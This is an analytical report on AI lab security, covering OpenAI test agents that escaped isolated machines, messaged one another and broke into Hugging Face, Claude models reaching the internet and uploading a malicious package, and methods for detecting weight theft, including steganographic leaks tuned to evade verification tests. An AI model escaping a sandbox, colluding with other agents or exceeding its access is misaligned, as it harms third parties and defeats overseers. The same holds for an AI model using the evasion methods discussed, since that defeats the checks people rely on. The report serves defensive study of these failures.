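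The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these began looking for the answers elsewhere. They got out of their test machines through previously unknown flaws in a shared server, reached the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face might have the solutions. Agents that were supposed to work separately also left one another messages and shared what they found.

OpenAI's technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) give the following sequence.

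| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages on the shared server and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw both |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the shared server | An alarm went off, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI found the compromise, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
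| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI did not react |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alarm led OpenAI to stop the test |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They had spent several days getting to that stage, so the press report that the attack took hours fits only the stage itself. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the research institute METR found that about 700 agents took part directly. About 1,200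 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI says that none of this improved the agents' test scores.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the language model it uses to sort security data flagged it by connecting several signals. The company then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions in hours instead of days, although commercial models had refused to help. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last recorded action came on the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. That was about two and a half days after the agents first extracted private data from Hugging Face's servers.

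This was quick enough to end the attack but too slow to prevent serious damage. Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that signals didn't reach responders that quickly in July.

OpenAI took longer to understand what was going on. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attackers had affected any of OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its own agents had collected.

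### What the incident revealed about OpenAI's defences

OpenAI had "tested and validated" the isolated environment before the incident, and its first public statement called the environment highly isolated (OpenAI, 2026). The test machines had no direct internet connection, but they could contact a shared server that did. OpenAI didn't know about the flaws in that server, so it could not have fixed them beforehand, but it could have asked what would happen if somebody took control of the server. Mapping the network on the assumption that an attacker could capture any machine would probably have shown the path to the internet, even if nobody had found the flaws.

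OpenAI's first repair also shows why a lab should test again after every change. On 5 and 6 July the company blocked the route it knew about and rebuilt the server. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and early on 8 July the agents reached the internet again by another route. If OpenAI had set agents to attack the rebuilt server in a closed copy of the network, it might have found that route before the agents being tested could use it against anyone else.

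Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The team that saw the agents' messages in late May had information that the leaders handling the July outage lacked. OpenAI's first statement said its security team had discovered the activity internally but did not mention the earlier warnings, which the company disclosed in August.

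An attacker as fast as these agents can do a great deal while people are still investigating. After the alarm on 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to start shutting down the tests. In that time the agents took over the research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

OpenAI also had AI monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring using lessons from the incident, so the estimate may make the monitors look better than they are. We also can't infer much from it about detecting human attackers, who don't write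 out their reasoning where the lab can read it.

The incident was an unrealistic test of how well OpenAI could resist a thief. The agents started inside the network, whereas an outside attacker would first have to get in. They also had a lot of computing power and a model that no outsider had. OpenAI's staff knew that a hacking test was running, so they had an innocent explanation for suspicious activity and might have reacted faster to an outsider.

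Other differences make the result more worrying. The agents were noisy enough to crash a server, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. A state agency would be much more careful. It might also disguise its activity as a legitimate hacking test, and staff who accepted the same innocent explanation could then miss a real attack.

An agent inside the research network is in a similar position to an insider, and SL3 security should stop insiders. The agents were looking for test answers rather than weights, so we don't know whether the controls around the weights would have held. But the incident is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI's research systems were as secure in July as the rough SL3 estimate for frontier labs implies.

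### OpenAI's changes and its outside testers

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges. In the earlier example, these changes would be like removing the build server or deleting its saved password. They can cut many attack paths at once, including ones nobody has found. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and reported that the changes were very expensive and delayed its research.

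OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that in October the company used its strongest models to test the boundaries of the environment where it trains new ones.

OpenAI is also using outsiders to test its systems. On 2 November it announced a security sprint with Cathedral, a firm whose researchers will use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's systems. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reports a separate project with Hacktron, the firm that broke into OpenAI in September with help from Claude. OpenAI is also raising its bug bounty rewards, according to Hale's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* (2026).

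Cathedral's researchers bring different expertise, but they will use the same models as OpenAI's staff, so they may miss some of the same weaknesses. A tester using a rival lab's model would probably miss fewer of them.

Higher rewards may also be needed to keep independent researchers interested. Mosk found that after Project Glasswing began, researchers who had worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. The firms' own teams had probably found many of the easier flaws first, which is good for security. But if outside researchers go elsewhere, a lab has fewer people looking for the flaws its AI can't find.

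## Detecting weight theft from unusual activity

Testing reduces the number of attack paths into a lab, but an intruder may still find one the lab missed. The lab then has to notice the theft before the thief finishes. Anomaly detection, which flags activity that departs from a normal pattern, has long produced more false alarms than people can review. But it suits model weights unusually well, because the files are so large that copying them takes time and leaves traces.

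### What a detector can see

A detector searches the logs from computers on a lab's network for signs of theft. Most of the signs below come from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), which simulates attacks in a company modelled on Google's published infrastructure.

| Log | What it records | Possible sign of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Logins | Who signed in, from which device and place | One account signs in from two distant countries within an hour |
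| File reads | Which account or program read which files, and how much | An employee's personal job loads the weights of a model that customers use |
| Process behaviour | Which programs ran and what they did | A program that nobody has seen before starts on a server |
| Outgoing traffic | How much data each machine sent, and where | A machine begins sending data to a new address |

None of these signs proves much by itself. The new program could be an update, for example. The detector therefore needs a baseline of normal activity for each account and machine.

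The simplest way for a detector to learn what activity is normal is to count. If an account reads an average of 40 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 10, the detector flags a day when the account reads 90, which is five standard deviations above the average. The detector can also record combinations, such as which accounts use which machines, and flag new ones. Other methods learn the usual order of events or which machines normally contact one another.

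A baseline has to be detailed enough to separate theft from routine copying. In Canale's simulation, every method that kept false alarms manageable missed bulk copying that appeared in only one log. Canale then added baselines for each account, database table and hour of the day, and these found 29 of the 39 missed cases without adding false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alarms about nightly backups and missed most of the sudden jumps in copying between sites. Canale designed this fix after seeing what the detectors had missed, so it may do worse against new attacks. Stealing weights is bulk copying, so a lab should check whether its own detectors miss copying that appears in only one log.

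### Why research work is hard to model

Baselines work best for people who do much the same thing every day. A researcher at an AI lab may start a project that involves files they have never opened, a dozen new software packages and a thousand chips running overnight. Researchers also have good reasons to copy weights, such as testing a model on a different cluster. An intruder with a researcher's login could do all of this and appear to be starting another new project.

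According to *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that detectors trained on benchmark data rarely cope with the variety of real traffic. A detector trained on normal activity can flag something new but can't determine whether it is malicious, and nearly everything new in a research lab is harmless.

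A lab can make suspicious activity easier to detect by restricting what people can do with the weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several such controls, including cloud settings that prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter, and sensitive systems that reject requests from unapproved network locations even if the credentials are valid. An attempt to break one of these rules is suspicious whatever the person usually does. The rules don't help when someone uses an authorised account to take permitted actions for a bad reason, so the lab still needs a model of normal behaviour.

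### The base-rate problem

Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Stefan Axelsson set out this objection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

Suppose a lab logs 10 million events a day, and one of them is a real theft. Its detector catches 99% of thefts but also flags 0.1% of harmless events, which is its false-positive rate. It therefore raises about 10,000 false alarms a day, and an analyst who picks an alarm at random has about a 0.01% chance of picking the theft. *BARS* (2026), a paper on reducing false alarms, uses the example of a 1% false-positive rate for a network of this size, which would mean about 100,000 false alarms a day.

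If a second stage, perhaps an AI model that reads each alarm, drops 99% of the false alarms and keeps the true one, about 100 false alarms a day remain, and roughly 1% of alarms are real. A large security team could read that many. But this example assumes a theft every day, which is far too many. If a lab faces one real attempt a year, the team would read about 36,500 false alarms for each true one, and would probably stop taking them seriously long before the theft.

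Catching more thefts barely changes this. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% adds one true alarm every 100 days, while cutting the false-positive rate to one in a million reduces the first stage's false alarms from 10,000 a day to 10. But a detector can also lower its false-positive rate by missing more attacks. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) therefore argues that a useful comparison must report both rates for the same detector at the same setting.

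A lab can also evaluate larger units than single events, such as each account's activity over a day. If its 10 million daily events come from 2,000 accounts, a detector with the same 0.1% false-positive rate will raise about two false alarms a day. That rate is harder to reach for accounts, because an honest account produces 5,000 events a day on average and a few of them will look odd. But a theft usually leaves several traces, and combining them gives the detector more evidence than evaluating each one separately.

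### Whether newer methods solve these problems

Canale tested this approach in November 2026 on a simulated company with 200 people, 343 devices and about 415,000 logged events a day. The simulation included 26 types of attack, among them weight theft, along with harmless activity that looked similar. Canale measured how many attacks each method could find while raising at most ten false alarms a day, or about one for every 41,500 events.

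The best methods kept a risk score for each account and machine. Each suspicious sign has a weight w between 0 and 1, lower for common signs, and raises the current risk r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). Three signs with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 together produce a risk of about 0.75, above the alarm threshold of 0.7, which none would reach alone. The score halves every six hours. One version also passed some of the risk to linked accounts and machines, so that a strange login and a strange job on a server counted together. Within the limit of ten false alarms, this linking raised the share of attacks found across several layers of the company's systems from 62% to 81%.

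| Method | False alarms a day at its usual setting | Attacks found at that setting | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns of known attacks | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Learned baselines alone | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Rules with exceptions for known harmless cases | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Those rules and baselines combined, with linked risk scores | 19 | 71% | 71% |

In a longer and more varied simulation, the complete system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, after a language model closed some of the weaker alarms. It found 57% in three new simulated worlds. These results are a good answer to Axelsson, at least for a company where every log is available and about 49 attacks happen each day. Real companies are also much larger. When Canale multiplied the people and traffic by ten, one of the better methods found 32% of attacks within ten false alarms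 a day, down from 62%.

The results that bear on Sommer and Paxson's argument are much less encouraging. The complete system found 88% of attacks of the types its rules were tuned on, but only 17% of attacks of the types Canale had held back. Canale also tried these methods on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a friendly team had staged attacks. The baselines flagged about 32,000 new combinations a day. Even when Canale allowed 100 false alarms a day, only one alarm identified any of the staged attacks. Los Alamos is a research institution, so this test may be the best available evidence of how the methods would perform at an AI lab. However, Canale had only one kind of log from Los Alamos, and most of the method's strength comes from combining several.

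The simulation gives mixed evidence on how much constant change matters. A product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday raised false alarms only from 30 to 35 a day. But when the simulated staff installed 300 harmless new programs a day, the detector found only 5% of attacks that used a new malicious program, down from 70%, because it had learned to treat new programs as unimportant. An AI lab, where people build new programs all day, seems closer to the second case. Scanning the program files themselves restored detection, but it produced 57 to 539 false alarms a day when harmless software came from unfamiliar development tools.

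The risk score in these systems also needs to fade quickly. Letting it fade over a day instead of an hour increased false alarms from about 10 a day to 120. But if the score fades quickly, an intruder who does one slightly odd thing each week may never raise it enough to trigger an alarm.

### Making theft slow

Weights give the defender an advantage that a customer database or a page of research notes doesn't, because a lab can cap how much data may leave a machine or network in a given time (an egress limit) and calculate how long a theft would take. The table below shows these times for a 1-terabyte model. The last column assumes that the thief first compresses the weights to one fourteenth of their size.

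| Egress limit | Time to copy 1 TB | Time after 14-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 10 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 16 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 3 months | 6.6 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years | 2.2 months |

Limiting outbound data to 10 gigabits a second would not help, because the theft would be over before anyone read the alarm. At 1 megabit a second, the theft would take three months, and even poor monitoring would have a good chance of catching it. If the lab had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder each day, the theft would succeed less than 1% of the time.

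The limit has to cover the whole network as well as each machine. If 10,000 servers each sent a different ten-thousandth of the model at 10 megabits a second, the theft would take 80 seconds instead of nine days.

Compression weakens the defence considerably. Companies already compress models two- or fourfold to run them cheaply, but a thief can compress them further because the stolen copy doesn't have to work until the thief has repaired it with extra training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) reduced each weight of a 1.5-billion-weight model from 16 bits to 1.15, then retrained the model briefly. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. They call the compression 16-fold, although their figures work out to about 14-fold. In the three-month example above, it would raise the thief's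 chance of success from under 1% to about 71%.

It is less clear that the method works as well on large models. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, perhaps 160-fold for one with 70 billion weights. That estimate is based on how closely the compressed weights resembled the originals, and they didn't test whether the compressed model performed well. When they compressed a 7-billion-weight model about tenfold and gave it a twentieth as much retraining, its MMLU score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%. More retraining would probably have helped. A lab should plan for at least tenfold compression, but the evidence for a hundredfold is weak.

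The same team tried to protect the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together, also gave limited protection, because an attacker could undo much of the rearrangement. A hidden watermark recording when and where a copy was stored added little overhead and survived some further training, but the team didn't test whether a thief could remove it. The watermark also only helps a lab trace a theft that has already happened.

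Anthropic limits egress through network controls and, as of February 2026, was also running automated anomaly detection on central logs. It designed these protections against criminals, activists and corporate spies. It said that stopping state attackers who use new zero-day attacks would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

### The channel that has to stay open

A lab can't set the egress limit on its inference servers to zero, because the servers have to send responses to customers. Providers often send out hundreds of gigabytes a day. An intruder who controls one of the servers could use steganography, hiding pieces of the model in ordinary-looking responses to an accomplice's accounts. A filter can catch a response full of random numbers, but it will probably miss a paragraph that reads normally and encodes the data in its choice of words.

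The speed of such a leak depends on what the product sends. Brown and colleagues modelled an intruder with 200,000 accounts who could use a tenth of the outgoing data to steal a model the size of GPT-4. Under their assumptions, the theft would take about 16 years through text alone, but about four months if each account also received one image a day. Compressing the model 32-fold would cut these times to about six months with text alone and four days with images, though their experiments suggest that the stolen model would lose much of its ability. They propose keeping a language model's weights on separate machines from those that send images and audio, so that an intruder on the machines holding the weights cannot use the larger channel.

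Inference verification examines the text itself. The method in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) relies on the lab knowing how its model should have produced each response. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server uses a random number to choose one. Computers generate these numbers from a starting value called a seed, so the server should choose the same tokens again when given the same model, request and seed.

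The check has three steps:

1. A separate system logs each request and response, along with the seed and the version of the model.
2. A trusted server, isolated from the one that customers use, takes a random sample of the logs and repeats the calculation.
3. It compares the tokens, and the security team investigates if too many of them differ.

An intruder who changes words to carry a message will cause mismatches. Checking a response takes much less computing time than writing it, because the trusted server already has the finished text and can process every position at once, which uses the hardware about three to five times as efficiently. The server can also check only a sample of responses. If 1% of responses carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

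### Harmless mismatches

Uncompromised servers don't always reproduce their own answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can change with how many requests a server is handling. This usually doesn't affect the answer, but if two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one the model picks.

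Rinberg and colleagues sent the same request with the same seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times. At about 95% of the points in the text, all the responses that had been identical so far continued with the same token. At nearly all the other points, they continued with one of two tokens. On a small model the researchers ran themselves, 99.8% of the points had only one continuation.

The verifier must therefore check whether rounding could plausibly explain each mismatch. It scores how likely an honest server would be to choose the token, given the seed and a small amount of numerical noise, and treats a very unlikely token as suspicious. If the token also ranks low in the model's predictions, the verifier classifies it as dangerous.

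The check also limits how much an intruder can leak without failing it. If the verifier would accept only one token at some position, the intruder can't send any information there. If it would accept two, the intruder can send one bit. With a free choice from the whole vocabulary, each token could carry about 16 bits. Adding up the bits available at each position gives the maximum leak for any encoding the intruder might use.

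Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 real user requests. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, an intruder could use less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity without failing the check. They calculate that stealing a 1-terabyte model through a service that sends a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. (The paper writes the daily traffic as "1000Gb", but the one-day figure works only if this means gigabytes.)

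The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The graphs show the rate in per cent, so the abstract is probably missing a percent sign. The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. If errors are independent, an honest response of 500 tokens has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm at the lower rate and about a 99% chance at the higher one. Even at the lower rate, a service that sends a million such responses a day would have false alarms in about 50,000 of them.

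The 200-day figure is also uncertain because it assumes the weights can't be compressed. If the thief could shrink them 14-fold, 200 days would become about two weeks. But the thief would have to use every response the service sends and get as much as possible out of each one, so a real thief would probably be much slower.

The guarantee also depends on several conditions:

- The intruder has not compromised the trusted server, and can't alter the logs or send anything that the logs don't record.
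- The intruder can't predict which responses the lab will check.
- The intruder can't choose the seeds, since a choice of seed can itself carry a message.
- Nothing leaks through the timing of the responses.

A lab can make the first condition more realistic by letting the trusted server send out almost nothing except its verdicts. The lab can also require every outgoing response to match an incoming request, so that a thief needs accomplices with accounts. The experiments did not cover the common commercial practice of speeding up a model by having a smaller one draft the text.

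### A test that can run indefinitely

Rinberg and colleagues let each lab decide how many suspicious tokens should raise an alarm. If the lab reacts to every one, legitimate traffic will set off alarms constantly, but if it waits for a very strange response, a patient thief can stay below the threshold. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr published a solution in October 2026 in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers.

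The test looks for mismatches where the leading tokens were not close to a tie, which are much rarer on an honest server. It first measures how often these mismatches occur during a period when the lab trusts the server. Counting all mismatches wouldn't be enough, because between 41% and 87% of honest responses from the four test models contained at least one.

The test then works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the server's honesty, at odds that are fair or slightly unfavourable if the server is honest. Suppose at most 10% of honest responses contain a suspicious mismatch. If the gambler makes the largest bet the test allows, a response with a suspicious mismatch multiplies the money by 5.5, and a response without one halves it. If the server is honest, the average multiplier is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average.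 But if a thief causes suspicious mismatches in half the responses, the money grows 2.75-fold with every two responses and passes 200 units after about 12.

The test raises an alarm when the money reaches 200 units. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler who starts with one unit and has no advantage has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the game lasts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the chance that they measured the honest rate wrongly, so the total chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. The full test runs seven of these games, each with a different definition of a near tie, and averages the money across them.

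A 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm is far more useful to a lab than a small error rate per token. The limit holds only while conditions stay as they were during the trusted period. If customers start asking different kinds of questions, or engineers change the hardware or software, the lab has to measure the honest rate again. Running a separate test for every server would also increase false alarms, since 1,000 independent tests could produce as many as ten on average.

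The researchers tried the test on 1,000 simulated sequences of 250 responses for each model and setting. When the thief didn't know the seed, the test caught every sequence, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. It raised no false alarms on honest traffic. For comparison, they ran the earlier classifier, set to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token. It flagged nearly every honest sequence and missed this attack completely. However, the researchers chose that alarm rule themselves, and Rinberg and colleagues had not recommended it.

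A thief who knows the seed can restrict changes to places where mismatches are common even without tampering. This makes the leak slower and much harder to detect. The table shows the share of sequences that the test caught within 250 responses at three leak speeds.

| Model | About 0.007–0.010 bits per token | About 0.017–0.026 | About 0.030–0.047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 46% | 100% |
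| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The test missed almost all of these leaks on two of the four models, including the one that produced the 200-day result. Honest mismatches were more common on those two, which made the thief's harder to detect. Watching for longer would catch some slower leaks, but not those whose mismatches stay within the honest range.

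These leaks may be too slow to matter for stealing whole models. Suppose a service sends a terabyte of text a day, or about 250 billion tokens at four bytes each. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief using all of that text would need almost three years to steal a terabyte of weights, or about 11 weeks if the weights were compressed 14-fold. Over 11 weeks, the lab's other defences would have many more chances to catch the intruder. A lab could also limit the damage by keeping the seeds on a separate machine, so that an intruder on the inference server doesn't have them.

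### Anthropic's prototype

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built an inference verification prototype that runs on its production inference and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which has caught one extremely rare and harmless fault.

Catching the fault suggests that the signatures work on real traffic. But, as with signed firmware, a signature reveals only changes made after signing, so the lab still needs the replay check to show that the server didn't manipulate its choice of tokens. Anthropic hasn't published how much traffic the prototype checks, how many false alarms it raises, or whether it has caught a staged theft.

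### Small secrets, backups and stolen drives

All these methods work best on thefts that move a lot of data through a channel the lab is monitoring. Sending a 10-kilobyte description of a training method at 1 megabit a second would take less than a tenth of a second, so no practical egress limit would stop that theft.

Encryption keys are small too. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief could leak a 256-bit key in about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 responses as long as those in the October experiment. Even the faster attack on Qwen3-32B, which the test caught after a median of nine responses, could have leaked around 700 bits by then.

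Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a less closely guarded system and then needs only the key from the main one. Verifying responses would not reveal this theft, because the weights never passed through them. The researchers recommend protecting the keys with special hardware and restricting and logging every attempt to restore a backup.

Replay doesn't work on research machines either, because no trusted server can compute what a researcher should do next. A malicious employee could use valid credentials to copy a model to outside storage, and the lab would have to rely on egress limits, access rules and the less reliable kind of anomaly detection to stop them. If the employee carries the weights out on a drive, there is no network traffic to detect.

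## Using AI to watch insiders and sort security alerts

An employee who misuses valid credentials may leave nothing unusual in the logs. A colleague who checked every command the employee typed might still notice, but no company can afford to have half its staff watch the other half. In Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (2024), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation, argued that cheap AI labour could make this kind of monitoring practical. He said the same of other policies that would make theft by insiders much harder, which companies don't adopt because they take too much labour or mean trusting even more people. His argument is separate from the usual one about AI finding flaws in software.

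Shlegeris focuses on insiders because most outside attackers first have to impersonate one. Shlegeris asked whether a lab could apply methods from "AI control" to its human staff. AI control is research on getting useful work out of AI models that might be trying to cause harm. One common method is to have a trusted model check what an untrusted model does.

### Four policies that took too much work

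A lab could have an AI read every command an engineer types, along with its context, before it runs. If a command looked very suspicious, the AI would block it and alert another employee. If it looked only slightly odd, the AI would let it run and mark it for later review without telling the engineer. Labs already require a second person's approval for a few dangerous actions, and this would extend a similar check to every command.

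Suppose a lab's 2,000 engineers each type 500 commands a day, or one million in total. At 30 seconds per command, the lab would need more than 1,000 people reviewing commands for eight hours a day. If an AI reviewed them instead and read 2,000 tokens for each command, it would cost about $10,000 a day at RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens.

But a skilled engineer might write a command whose harmful effect the AI doesn't notice. Shlegeris therefore suggests "trust displacement", which means taking the dangerous access away from people. Instead of typing commands to restart a server, for example, an engineer would ask a system-administration AI in plain English, and the AI would write and run the commands. A trick is harder to hide in a short English request than in a page of code.

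Trust displacement also reduces the number of people an attacker could usefully bribe. If each administrator has an independent 1% chance of turning against the lab in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 39% with 50 administrators and about 5% with five. However, each of the remaining five might control an AI that can do everything the 50 could.

AI could also set much narrower permissions. Shlegeris's example is SELinux, a set of tools that can specify in detail what each program on a Linux computer may do. Few companies write their own detailed rules for it because the work is tedious. A single script might need 100 lines of permissions, and an engineer has to write them, run the script, work out which permission is missing and try again. An AI could do this quickly, and could remove the permissions when the project ended. The lab would have to make sure the AI didn't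 solve every problem by granting broader access.

AI could investigate many of the alarms that security teams now ignore. Suppose a server contacts an unfamiliar address at three in the morning. Somebody has to find out which program did it, who started that program and what it was supposed to do. If this takes an hour, a team with 200 alarms a day will investigate only the worst. An AI could investigate all 200 and give people the few it couldn't explain.

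Shlegeris was "very unsure" whether these measures would radically reduce the overall risk, but was more confident that an AI with a very good understanding of a lab's network should make it possible to drastically cut the risk of insiders taking large amounts of data. That covers model weights but not a training method that somebody can memorise. The argument also depends on the AI being trustworthy and hard for insiders to trick, which Shlegeris called a crucial problem. Redwood Research left open whether the models of the time were good enough, and noted that labs weren't planning such measures. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both working on some of them.

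### How OpenAI sorts its alerts

A security alert often contains little information, perhaps only that an employee has logged in from a new country. To sort it, a model can check whether the employee is travelling, whether they have used the device before, and which files they opened afterwards. It can then close the alert, pass it to a person with a summary of the evidence, or trigger an automatic response.

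At OpenAI, AI already makes this first assessment of almost all alerts, but Brockman doesn't list the "bounded automated responses" that some of them trigger. Ending a login session would be a natural one, since an innocent employee could log in again within minutes. A false alarm that shut down a training run would be far more expensive, so OpenAI probably leaves that decision to people.

OpenAI says it uses AI in this way to speed up the response and free security staff for work that needs judgement. Both reasons are plausible, but the company has given no figures for the AI's accuracy. Closing a real alert is a more serious error than passing on a harmless one, because nobody may ever look at the closed alert again, whereas a harmless one wastes a few minutes of somebody's time. A lab that counted only the hours saved would miss the alerts that were wrongly closed.

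Brockman advises other companies to introduce AI triage gradually. An agent first reviews old alerts that people have already resolved, without the power to change anything. It can then assess live alerts and, as the company's confidence grows, close some narrowly defined types of false alarm by itself. This is sensible, but most old alerts were harmless, so agreement with past decisions is weak evidence that the agent would recognise an attack.

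To measure how often an alert-sorting agent misses attacks, a lab has to stage attacks and see which alerts the agent closes. If the agent closes none of the alerts from 300 varied attacks, the lab can be about 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 1% of attacks like those. Staging that many would be hard for a human team, but a lab could do it with automated red-teaming. The lab would still learn little about how well the agent would catch an insider who tried something new.

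The best measured results still come from Canale's simulation, where the full system raised only about six false alarms a day but missed about two attacks in five. The July intrusion at Hugging Face is better evidence that triage by a language model can work outside a simulation, since the company's model flagged the intrusion. We can't estimate from one success how many attacks such a model would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

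Sorting alerts faster helps only if people act on them. In late June, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue despite an alarm. AI triage might have helped by connecting the alarm to the agents' messages that another OpenAI team had seen in May, but it would have needed access to both teams' records.

### Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal

Anthropic aims to have complete, central records of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027. It plans to have AI search those records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, a term it defines to include AI models as well as people. It calls this moving toward an "eyes on everything" state. Anthropic's roadmap still listed this as a goal in October 2026, with no report on how much of the work was finished.

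Central records matter because an insider's separate actions may each look harmless. Suppose a researcher copies an old version of a model, asks for a temporary exception to a network rule, and reserves a machine that few people use. Three different teams might each approve one of these actions, and only someone who saw all three would have a reason to ask questions.

AI monitoring will probably work better on AI insiders than on human ones. Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, and an agent's work leaves a written record of its commands and messages. But employees can plan a theft in person or on their private phones, in which case even perfect records of the lab's computers will contain only the later steps.

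Anthropic's experience with a related check shows why any monitor is hard to judge. The company checked a representative sample of its training data and rewards (the scores used to reinforce a model's behaviour) for conflicts with Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. This oversight process found nothing that existing reviews hadn't already caught, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later run also flagged nothing.

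When a monitor finds no problems, there may have been none to find, or it may have missed them. The obvious way to tell is to plant known problems and check whether the monitor finds them, as Anthropic already does with its code-review agents. An insider monitor needs the same kind of test because real spies should be rare, so most searches will find none even if the monitor works perfectly.

Complete records would also be worth stealing, because they would bring together training methods that are now scattered across the company. Anyone who got control of the AI that searches the records for suspicious employees could use it to find the company's best training methods. Anthropic would therefore have to protect the records about as carefully as it protects the weights.

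### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic has already searched its records of AI activity on a very large scale. In 2026 it learned that Claude models had reached the open internet during hacking tests that were supposed to be offline and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside company's test environment was misconfigured and that Anthropic had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests.

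Anthropic said in July that neither it nor its partner knew about the error until extra monitoring revealed it that month. The company announced three incidents on 30 July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public site where programmers share Python code.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first AI search, which covered 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, missed a fourth incident. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (Stan, 2026) reports that the incident happened in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed other organisations' systems, and that Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

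Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed all of those. Anthropic says the search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. A person who spent five minutes on each flagged transcript and worked 2,000 hours a year would have needed nearly 400 years.

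This is strong evidence for Shlegeris's point about labour, since no company would have hired people to do the same job. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents. Finding them again was an easy test, and the earlier search had found only three of them. The first scan flagged about 2.3 million transcripts for every real incident, so Claude did nearly all the work of removing false positives. The figures don't include how many harmless transcripts Claude passed on to people.

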